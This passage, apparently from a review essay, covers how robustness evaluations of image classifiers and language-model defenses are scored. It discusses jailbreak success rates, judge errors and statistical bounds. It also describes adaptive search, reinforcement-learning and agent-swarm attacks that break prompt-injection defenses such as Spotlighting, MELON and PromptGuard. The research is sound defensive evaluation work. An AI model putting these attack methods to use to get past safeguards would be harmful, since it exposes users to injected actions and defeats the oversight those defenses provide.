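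The rules kept out some badly inflated scores. DiffPure's developers reported 70.64%, which would have put it first, since the best leaderboard entry from before 2022 is at 66.56%. Later attacks cut DiffPure's figure by more than a third. But the rules also mean that a reader can't tell from the ranking whether purifiers are worse than adversarial training or just absent. The leaderboard's founders acknowledged this possible bias and promised to relax the rules once a reliable standard test existed.

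Developers of purifiers choose their own tests. *PurSAMERE* (2026) presents a purifier without randomness, which removes one of the difficulties, but still evaluates it with approximate gradients. A separate table listing the attack and static model for each excluded defense would have served readers better than leaving those defenses out.

### Diffusion purification since 2022

DiffPure was published too late to be included in the nine-defense study. The method adds enough random noise to an image to obscure the attacker's perturbation, then removes the noise with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In theory, the result should look like a natural image, which the classifier can handle.

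DiffPure's reported robust accuracy of 70.64% relied on an approximate gradient that saves memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned that choice, and *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two re-evaluations that found about 46%. In 2026, Du and colleagues measured 42.75% on 510 images. On only 100 images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they measured 22% and 34% for two classifiers, compared with the 41% and 44% that DiffPure's developers had reported. The robust accuracy of an older type of purifier fell from a reported 54.9% to 6.1%, though the lower figure is for a slightly modified version.

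Kassis and colleagues report less than 17.19% for diffusion purification. They found errors in all the earlier code for exact gradients, including one where rounding made the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. But they also account for randomness differently in their scoring, which can affect the result as much as the attack does.

Suppose a purifier fails to stop an adversarial image on 10% of its random draws. A test with one draw will usually count the defense as successful. If the attacker can submit the image ten times and needs only one success, the chance of a break is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the system instead purifies 50 copies and takes a majority vote, the attack will almost never work. Kassis and colleagues count an image as broken if any of several purifications fails, while Du and colleagues average over 50. Counting any failure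 as a break suits a spam filter, since a sender can keep trying, while averaging over 50 suits a system that actually runs 50 purifications per image.

Bad scoring can also make a defense look too weak. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported an attack that cut DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues reran the attack, scored its images over 50 draws, and got 61.57%. They warn that a test that stops at the first draw where the attack succeeds can overstate the attack's success.

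Voting restored only part of the robustness in the experiments of Kassis and colleagues. When they then used smooth changes spread over many neighboring pixels, accuracy fell to about zero even with voting. These changes do not follow the usual limit on each pixel, so that result doesn't belong in a ranking with the others. *TARO* (2026) introduces a new purifier in response. It kept 90.1% accuracy under this type of attack, while standard diffusion purifiers kept none. The test used 64 images, and TARO's developers ran the attack themselves, as DiffPure's developers did for the 70.64% figure.

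Small samples are common because the attacks are slow. *Keep It Real* (2025) needed two days on two data-center GPUs to attack a diffusion purifier on 64 images, and reduced the purifier's worst-case accuracy to 14.1%.

The re-evaluations show that diffusion purification gives an ordinary classifier some protection, but much less than its developers thought. Even at 42.75%, it is about 25 points behind the best adversarially trained network of the same design, and it is far slower. The difference in test images is too minor to explain that gap. Exact gradients have removed one reason for leaving purifiers off the leaderboard, but researchers still disagree about how to score defenses that use randomness.

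Purification may be more useful where retraining is not an option. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests purifiers placed in front of an AI shopping agent that chooses among five products on a web page. The attacker could alter one product photo, by up to 64/255 per color value. The paper compares defenses at settings that each lowered accuracy on clean pages by about three percentage points, much as Cruz and Hardt compared fairness methods at equal slack.

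A fast diffusion purifier kept 87.5% accuracy on 60 pages against an attacker who did not know about the defense, compared with 40.0% for simple JPEG compression. Against an adaptive attacker, who did know, the purifier kept 57.5% and JPEG compression 8.3%. The purifier was still well ahead, but a shop that relied on the first test would have expected one wrong choice in eight and could have faced more than two in five. A version with stronger noise kept 80.8% under the adaptive attack but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points.

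## Two jailbreak success rates that measured different things

Attacks on image classifiers share a limit on how much each pixel can change and a correct label to check the answer against. Attacks on chatbots have neither, so each research team decides how many attempts an attack gets and what counts as success. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) show how much these decisions matter in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, by re-examining a published comparison in which one jailbreak had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.89 and another had 0.31.

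### 392 tries against one

Huang, Gupta and colleagues reported those figures in 2023 for Llama 2 13B Chat, an open chatbot model. Their own attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its next word, such as temperature, which makes the choice more or less random. They drew eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model selected the response that looked most harmful, and a judge decided whether it was a success. The rival attack, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to the request. They ran GCG for 500 steps and then drew a single response.

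Suppose that each response to a goal is harmful with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *K* responses are then harmless with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so

*P(at least one success in K tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^K*

With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 0.98. If the model behaves safely on a goal 99 times in 100, that goal would almost always count as a success for the first attack and almost never for an attack with one response. GCG may still be the weaker attack, but we can't tell from these two figures. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well, using strings from different steps of its search.

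They also tested whether the settings mattered by drawing 49 responses per goal under each one. The ASR for a single response stayed near 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the ASR for any of 49 responses rose with temperature, because successes were spread over more goals. For example, suppose that attacks always succeed on 20 goals in 100 and never on the other 80. The ASR is then 20% for either one try or 49. If attacks instead succeed one time in five on every goal, the ASR is still 20% for one try but almost 100% for 49.

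Repeating a plain request can rival an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a high temperature, and measured an ASR of 0.83. The requests came from an earlier evaluation of 17 jailbreaks. Most of those jailbreaks scored below 0.6 on this model with about 50 tries, and the best scored 0.88. That evaluation compared them with plain requests sent only once, which scored 0.31.

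The two evaluations used different judges, and 0.83 is probably too high. Many of the 160 requests were not harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

Their judge also seems lenient. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 other requests to the same model 100 times each, at an ordinary temperature, and the same classifier gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%. A language model with stricter written criteria gave 50%, and an informal reading by one of the researchers gave about 42%. Repetition still had a large effect, because all the automated judges in this study had scored single responses to the same requests at 0%.

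A new jailbreak should therefore have to beat the plain request repeated the same number of times.

### What a success rate estimates

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity a study tries to estimate. An ASR is calculated from particular goals, responses and verdicts, but readers use it to draw conclusions about a wider population, such as all the harmful requests a model might receive. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are comparable in a way that bears on the conclusion. Measurement validity means that each ASR measures its estimand well.

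They liken the 392-to-1 test to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be incoherent.

Researchers use the name ASR for several different estimands. If each try on a goal succeeds independently with probability 0.2, the chance of counting that goal as a success depends heavily on the rule:

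| Rule for success | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| the only try succeeds | 20% |
| any of five tries succeeds | 67% |
| all five tries succeed | 0.03% |

The second rule suits an attacker who needs one harmful answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the third rule to measure how reliably an attack works. Some studies instead report the success rate of the best single version of an attack. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the best of three prompt templates had an ASR of 69% on the open model Mistral-7B, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88% of the goals.

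The number of tries can also change which attack ranks first. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One trailed after a single try but led by the fifteenth. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewrites requests beat one that uses fictional scenarios by 64% to 32%, but the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses and the fictional attack only one. When each could draw at most five, the fictional attack led by 66% to 16%. The new limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. Attacks given the same number of tries may also use different amounts of computation.

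A graph of ASR against the number of tries avoids the choice of a single number. Feng and colleagues show how to extend such a graph without running every try. They assume that the success probability varies between goals according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. From the ASR at *n* tries, they estimate the ASR at a larger number *N*:

*ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) · (n/N)^a*

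The exponent *a* is small when many goals have a success probability close to zero. For example, if *a* = 0.4 and all of the first 100 tries fail for half of the goals, all 1,000 tries fail for about 20%. Predictions for 1,000 tries based on 100 tries per goal were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

### How a judge's errors change a ranking

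Two tests with the same estimand can still give misleading ASRs if the judge makes mistakes. Let *α* be the true share of harmful responses, with one response per goal. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Adding the two groups gives

*expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)*

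In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems are equally safe (*α* = 0.5) and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The numbers below are for 100 responses from each system.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses that the judge flags | 38 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Harmless responses that the judge flags | 8 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Mistakes | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

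System B looks less safe only because the judge's mistakes on its responses are mostly false alarms. This can happen even when the same judge scores every system and has the same overall accuracy on each.

Something similar happened in a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the published results. The automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's responses safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers rated 92% and 90% safe, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* ≈ 0.38). The judge had underestimated the safety of both models, but Claude's by more.

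Judges can also rank attacks very differently. Nguyen and colleagues tested jailbreaks that translate the request into a less common language. Their ASR was 96.0%, the highest of eight attacks, when a program checked the responses for refusal phrases, but 2.7%, the lowest, when the language model with stricter criteria judged them. The researchers read 50 of the responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

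*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with people on 6,642 responses to harmful requests. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Another judge had already flagged every response in the study, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to recognize, so the result doesn't show that the judges are this unreliable on ordinary output. The study is more informative about attacks that generate many responses and keep whatever a judge flags. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest attack success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

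False alarms accumulate over repeated tries, just as real successes do. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that if a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its mistakes are independent, 50 tries produce at least one false success on 39.5% of goals. With 392 tries, the figure is 98%, even for a model that never gives a harmful answer.

If people label a sample of responses, researchers can estimate both error rates and solve the earlier equation for *α*:

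*α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)*

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which gives 0.5 for both systems in the example above. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the correction's denominator is then close to zero. Researchers also can't apply a judge's error rates measured on one model to another unless the judge has the same error rates on both.

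### Repeated tries and judge errors across stages

Chouldechova and colleagues compare attacks and models, not defenses, so applying their argument to safety methods at different stages is partly inference.

*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that repeated tries are separate attempts only if the attack, the model or the defense involves some randomness. Imagine two input filters that each let through 10% of attacks on the first try, in front of a model that answers everything. One filter is fixed, so the same ten goals in 100 get through no matter how often the attacker repeats the prompts. The other gives each prompt a new 10% chance on every try, so after 50 tries, 99.5% of goals have got through at least once. Safety training resembles the random filter because a chatbot normally draws a new answer each time. A test that repeats identical prompts many times will therefore tend to favor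 a fixed input filter over safety training, while a test with one try will hide the difference. An attacker who rewords the prompt gets new chances against the fixed filter too, so a report should state whether the prompts varied.

The judge may also make different mistakes on each kind of defense. A filter usually replaces a blocked answer with a stock message. A language model judge should recognize that message as a refusal almost every time. But a phrase-matching judge will score every blocked request as a successful attack if the message isn't on its list of refusals.

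Methods that change the weights can produce stranger output. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) describes models that begin a harmful answer and then switch to meaningless text. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reports that human checks of a widely used judge found a false positive rate of 43% on a circuit-breaking model, though the rate varied between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not test defenses, but it predicts that meaningless text of this kind will make judges less reliable.

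Even a much smaller difference could reverse a ranking. Suppose that a filter and an altered model each allow harmful answers on 5% of goals, and that the judge catches 90% of those answers. If the judge never flags the filter's stock message as harmful but flags 10% of the altered model's garbled text, the expected ASRs are 4.5% for the filter and 14% for the altered model. A developer would choose the filter because of a difference that comes entirely from the judge. Beyer and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new attack or defense check about 100 responses by hand. A live leaderboard would have to do this for each new entry.

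### What small samples can show

Chance alone makes many comparisons inconclusive. Beyer and colleagues calculate that if an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 goals, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Researchers often use fewer goals, sometimes 40 or 50, and don't always document how they chose them.

A test with no successes is informative too, but it does not show that the risk is zero. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

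*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n*

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. No harmful answers in 520 trials gives an upper bound of 0.57%, or about one in 174. This is useful evidence about common failures but not rare ones. A model that gives harmful answers to one request in 1,000 would still give none in this test 59% of the time. Getting the upper bound below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no harmful answers.

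Comparing the harm rates of two models takes more data than setting a bound on the rate for one. According to Kaur, a researcher needs about 3,700 requests per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 requests per model, the chance is about 23%.

These calculations assume independent trials, but benchmarks often contain families of similarly worded requests. If families have *m* members on average and outcomes within a family have a correlation of *ρ*, a standard approximation is to divide the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten members and a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper bound roughly doubles to 1.1%.

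The dependence is even stronger in adaptive attacks. In Kaur's view, a tester who sends 100 prompts, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial, because the independent unit is the whole campaign. Ten separate campaigns with no success would give an upper bound of about 26% on the success rate, however many prompts each contained. Developers who count the prompts instead will report a bound that is far too low.

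Reports can also mix up prompts and responses. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic drew five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what a user experiences.

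The upper bound also depends on how many harmful answers the judge detects. If it detects only half of them, the bound for 520 clean results doubles to about 1.1%. If its miss rate is unknown, the results give no bound, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues about automated judges in general. A bound from static attacks also does not apply to adaptive ones.

Results also vary with the many small choices in setting up a test, which confidence intervals don't capture. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of prompt format, number precision and character filtering, and its ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Without the standard system message (the developer's standing instructions), it fell to 47%. They used only 100 goals, so part of the 14-point range may be chance, but the fall to 47% is too large to be chance. In another of their tests, an error in handling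 a single invisible space reduced the attack's ASR on Llama 2 from 91% to 63%, so a defense tested with that error would have looked much stronger than it was.

### When no rate is needed

One could object that red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses, does not have to measure anything, and Chouldechova and colleagues agree. A single harmful answer proves that a failure is possible and gives the developer something to fix, however many tries it took. Kaur adds that reproducing a failure shows that a model is capable of a behavior, while no number of clean results can show that it is not.

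Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small tests can also be enough when the effect is large. If an attack succeeds on all 50 goals in a test, its true success rate on similar goals is almost certainly above 94%, and the defense has failed. If it succeeds on none of the 50, the true rate could still be nearly 6%.

A developer choosing between two defenses still needs rates, because testers may find at least one failure in each. A single failure can even be evidence for a lower rate. By Kaur's formula, exactly one harmful answer in 520 trials is about seven times as likely if the true rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%.

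## Twelve language-model defenses under adaptive attack

Developers of language-model defenses have often tested them with static attacks, or with a general attack program not designed for the defense being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses with methods adapted to each one. Most of the twelve had attack success rates (ASRs) near zero in their original evaluations. Under adaptive attack, most of the twelve had ASRs above 90%.

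Some of these defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, where the user wants harmful output. Others are meant to stop prompt injection, where a third party hides instructions in an email, web page, or other content that the model reads while working for an honest user. For example, an assistant might open a calendar entry that contains an instruction to send a private file to a stranger. Refusing to continue is a poor defense against prompt injection because the user still wants the task done.

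### Four classes of defense

Prompting defenses add or rearrange text. Spotlighting marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO uses optimization to find a safety prompt that blocks a set of known jailbreaks. All three are inference-time methods, although most of RPO's computation happens beforehand.

The second class of defenses trains models against known attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach a model to ignore instructions that arrive inside data, and Circuit Breakers scrambles a model's response to harmful text. These defenses are post-hoc methods because they change the weights of existing models.

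Filters act at inference time. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless text and known attacks. Model Armor is a commercial filter from Google.

Secret-knowledge defenses also act at inference time, and they depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while reading the suspicious text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the text has probably taken control of it. MELON runs an agent (a model that can use tools such as email) a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the data it read and not from the user.

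The study therefore covers nine inference-time methods and three post-hoc methods. It offers no evidence about filtering pretraining data.

### What the attackers could see and do

Nasr and colleagues define three levels of attacker access: the weights and internal states (white-box access), outputs with their probabilities, and outputs alone. None of these attackers can change the weights. The study therefore does not test hostile fine-tuning, which threatens post-hoc methods most, and its results do not reflect how easily filters can be removed from a downloaded model.

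All four types of attacker repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results, and used the best attempts to propose better ones.

- Gradient attacks use the model's internals to choose changes to the text. The researchers consider them unreliable on language models and used one only against RPO.
- In reinforcement learning, an attacking model revised each attempt over five rounds, in 32 separate sessions per case. Its own weights were then adjusted toward whatever had scored well.
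- In the search attack, one language model rewrote promising earlier attempts, eight at a time, while another graded the results. It could send up to 800 queries per case.
- People competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Automated attackers can also learn to fool the scoring program. In one run against StruQ, the attacker raised its score with repetitive text that revealed little about the defense. The researchers checked all their attacks by hand for this reason.

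### Static and adaptive results

The researchers ran the search attack against eight of the defenses on 80 cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent handles simulated email, chat and travel bookings. They tested the other four on different benchmarks, mostly the ones used in the defenses' original papers.

| Defense | Class | Static ASR on AgentDojo | Adaptive ASR | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
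| Spotlighting | prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% | search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% | search |
| RPO | prompting | tested elsewhere | 98% | reinforcement learning |
| Circuit Breakers | training | tested elsewhere | 100% | reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | training | tested elsewhere | 100% | reinforcement learning |
| MetaSecAlign | training | 2% | 96% | search |
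| Protect AI | filter | 15% | 90% | search |
| PromptGuard | filter | 26% | 94% | search |
| PIGuard | filter | 0% | 71% | search |
| Model Armor | filter | 28% | 90% | search |
| Data Sentinel | secret knowledge | tested elsewhere | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task | reinforcement learning |
| MELON | secret knowledge | 23% | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design | search |

The filter results are for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the MELON results for Llama 3.3 70B.

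Static tests were misleading in more than one way. PIGuard cut the static ASR on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 0%, but the static attack was too weak, and the search attack still succeeded in 71% of cases. Spotlighting's low static ASR came from the base model. In the detailed results, its static ASR is 1% only when it runs on top of MetaSecAlign, which had a static ASR of 5% by itself. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static ASR only from 30% to 28%. Testing the undefended model as well would have shown how little Spotlighting added, even without an adaptive attack.

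In the most extreme case, GPT-5 Mini with no added defense had a static ASR of 0% and an adaptive ASR of 75%. Any defense placed in front of it would therefore get a perfect static score.

MELON's two figures show how much an attacker's knowledge of the defense can matter. The search reached 76% without being told about the defense, because some of its attacks happened to work only in the run with the real request. It reached 95% when given a full description of MELON.

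### People against programs

More than 500 people entered the competition, which had 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks. They beat all 40, finding 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON, without being told which defense they faced or whether there was one.

The researchers could compare people with the search attack on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors people because hundreds of them could try a scenario, while the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. The search was therefore roughly as good as a strong individual, but the larger group found attacks that it missed.

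Each defense in the competition had a paired challenge with the same task and no defense, and the researchers calculated success rates by dividing successful submissions by all submissions. With PromptGuard, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. With MELON, the rate against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 11.1% to 0.4%. The increase with PromptGuard doesn't show that it makes a model easier to attack, because participants chose what to attempt, differed greatly in skill and could submit as often as they liked. A single participant could therefore shift a rate, whether a persistent beginner who lowered it or an expert who raised it.

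### Why the twelve results are not a ranking

Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". An attack succeeded if it made the model give a harmful answer under Circuit Breakers, output a fixed phrase under StruQ, perform the wrong classification task under Data Sentinel, or make an unwanted tool call under MELON. The researchers also chose the attack they expected to work best against each defense. Against filters, the attack search received the filter's verdict and confidence score, which other defenses don't produce. Attack success rates of 100% against StruQ and 71% against PIGuard therefore don't establish that PIGuard is the better defense.

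The AgentDojo results are easier to compare because the researchers tested seven add-on defenses against the same search on the same models. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed when not under attack.

| Defense | ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | ASR, GPT-5 Mini | ASR, Llama 3.3 70B | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 99% | 75% |
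| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 100% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 94% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 61% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 99% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 82% | 59% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 95% | 58% |

Even here, the ranking of defenses depends on the base model. Spotlighting has the highest ASR of the seven on Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lowest on GPT-5 Mini. With 80 cases, the 95% confidence interval around an ASR of 47% runs from about 36% to 58%, so Spotlighting's narrow lead over PIGuard on GPT-5 Mini could be sampling error, but its improvement over no defense is too large for sampling error alone to explain. The paper's statement that prompting defenses add no robustness is therefore too strong for that model, although the search ran only once per case and its results vary a lot between runs.

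The filters' false positives are measured only indirectly, through the drop in ordinary tasks completed. Gemini completed 74% of these tasks without a defense and 39% with either PIGuard or Protect AI. Protect AI sometimes misclassified the secret an attacker was after as an attack and deleted it, so the researchers had to exclude those cases from its ASR. They conclude that all the filters substantially harm ordinary use, but PromptGuard, which stopped very few attacks, lowered Gemini's completion rate by only two percentage points.

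PIGuard thus achieved its lower ASR at a setting that prevented the agent from doing almost half of its useful work. A fair comparison would loosen PIGuard until the agent completed about as many tasks as it does with PromptGuard, then attack both again. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small advantage at a practical setting. They still recommend filters as one layer of a larger defense, because filters stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add.

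### Attackers with no limit on effort

The study assumes that attackers have a large amount of computing power. This assumption is suitable for testing whether a defense can be broken at all, but the attack success rate can be 95% whether each success took ten queries or ten thousand.

A few months earlier, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues had argued in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) that unconstrained attackers can usually bypass any defense. They consider such attackers more useful for checking a test than for modeling a realistic threat, and they want threat models to include the effort that attacks and defenses require.

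Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defense was effective, not how hard it was to break. Security researchers normally assume the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that a test measures the defense rather than the attacker's limits. They accept that a defense can rest on computational difficulty, as encryption does. But breaking encryption would take more computing than anyone has, whereas a defense that falls to a group of ordinary GPUs within 24 hours is only a modest obstacle. They leave attacks that need less computing to future work.

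This is a good reply to a developer who claims a defense is secure, but it is less helpful to one choosing among defenses that can all be broken. For example, a service that suspends accounts after repeated suspicious requests benefits from a defense that takes 100 attempts to break instead of 10.

In the study's data, the number of queries a successful search needed varied by model and defense. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median was 13 queries with no defense, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, it was 58 with no defense and 110 with MELON. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the effort an attack takes. Spotlighting's median on GPT-5 Mini was 73.5 queries, but fewer than half of the searches succeeded, so the median with failures included is above the 800-query limit.

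Because of that limit, the 47% for Spotlighting reflects a single search of up to 800 queries. The researchers expect that several parallel searches per case would also achieve a high attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini, so a more determined attacker would probably do better.

### How the list of attacks decides the order

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven earlier defenses and a new one, RETA, on the same base models. Each defense faced five static attacks on 420 AgentDojo cases and six adaptive attacks on 40 cases. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. TAP and genetic search, two of the adaptive attacks, use language models to refine their attempts.

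| Defense | Static average | TAP | Genetic search | Average of six adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 25.0% | 57.5% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 28.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 17.1% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 22.5% | 57.5% | 27.9% |
| PIGuard | 3.3% | 32.5% | 50.0% | 33.8% |
| Data Sentinel | 23.4% | 7.5% | 50.0% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 27.5% | 30.0% | 20.8% |
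| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 5.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| RETA | 2.9% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 2.9% |

A developer who had only the static results would choose PIGuard from the seven earlier defenses, but under adaptive attack it has the highest average attack success rate of all, slightly above no defense. Prompt Sandwiching, which just repeats the request, ranks fifth among the seven in the static test but second under genetic search.

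The ranking of defenses also depends on the adaptive attack. Data Sentinel looks much better than MELON under TAP (7.5% against 27.5%) and much worse under genetic search (50% against 30%). Each gap is eight cases out of 40, so chance may account for part of it. Averaging over all six attacks doesn't settle which defense is better, because the average depends on which attacks are included. An attacker who can choose freely will use whichever attack works best, so the highest ASR in a row is usually more informative than the average. Genetic search has the highest ASR against every defense in this table.

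In *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026), Mitra reported a similar dependence among activation-based defenses. That November, he announced that errors in the evaluation code had left the experimental results unsupported, so they can't count as evidence here.

### A defense trained on adaptive attacks

RETA, a two-stage post-hoc method, has the lowest ASR in every column above. In the first stage, an attacking model generates injections that succeed against the undefended model, with an extra reward for approaches that differ from earlier ones. In the second, the defended model trains on these attacks with reinforcement learning. It is rewarded for ignoring the injected task, finishing the user's task, and reasoning about whether its next action follows from the user's request.

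Nasr and colleagues predicted that training would help only if developers generated new attacks during training, as adversarial training does for image classifiers. The RETA experiments support this prediction. Genetic search had an attack success rate of 50% against a version trained only on static attacks. Training on generated attacks lowered the rate to 17.5%, and the full method lowered it to 7.5%.

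But the adaptive attacks in this test were fairly weak. He and colleagues chose the 40 cases because a simple static attack had already succeeded on them against the undefended model. Yet with no defense in place, genetic search succeeded on only 57.5% of them, and on 35% for the other base model, Llama 3.1 8B. In the earlier study, a search of the same type succeeded in every case against an undefended Llama 3.3 70B. The search in this test was limited to 200 queries rather than 800, and the models differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the attacker. Either way, RETA's low ASRs are only weak evidence that it would withstand a stronger attacker.

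RETA also has drawbacks. Under adaptive attack, the Qwen model finished 55.8% of users' tasks with RETA and 69.2% with MetaSecAlign. RETA's reasoning also made responses longer, raising the number of tokens by about three quarters on one group of ordinary tasks. Its developers ran the attacks, so RETA still needs independent testing by people trying to break it.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) show how much attack results depend on the attacker. Sixteen AI agents worked on each case in eight teams, shared notes, and could send 320 queries in total. The 100 cases tested only whether an injection could make a model call an unrelated tool, usually a harmless one. The researchers switched off external safeguards on the Gemini models, so the results for those models mainly reflect how Google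 trained them.

They kept the cases and the targets fixed and changed the model that the attacking agents ran on. These are the ASRs after 150 queries:

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% |

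The weaker attackers never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. No successes in 100 independent trials would put the 95% upper bound on the success rate near 3%, but that bound applies only to the attacker used in the trials. A stronger attacker had a success rate of 13%, which rose to 34% when it could use all 320 queries. The attack was adaptive in every column, so calling a test adaptive is not very informative unless the report also gives the attacker's model and budget.

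The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on what the attacker can learn. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself, the ASR rose from 27% to 39% if the attacker could read the target's reasoning. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, the ASR was 65% if the attacker started each case without any stored strategies, and 95% if it could save strategies that had worked and reuse them on later cases. Many tests make the attacker start afresh on every case, which real attackers have no reason to do.

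New defenses are hard to compare with old ones because researchers seldom release their adaptive attackers, for fear of misuse. Kurakin and colleagues found only one that they could rerun. It succeeded on 2 of 80 AgentDojo cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash protected by Google's external safeguards. Their own method succeeded on 6 of the 80 with 25 queries per case. In their new cases, the same model had no external safeguards and faced a stronger attacker with a larger budget, and 97% of the attacks succeeded. The model's attack success rate could therefore be 2.5% or 97%, depending on the test.

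### Defenses outside the model

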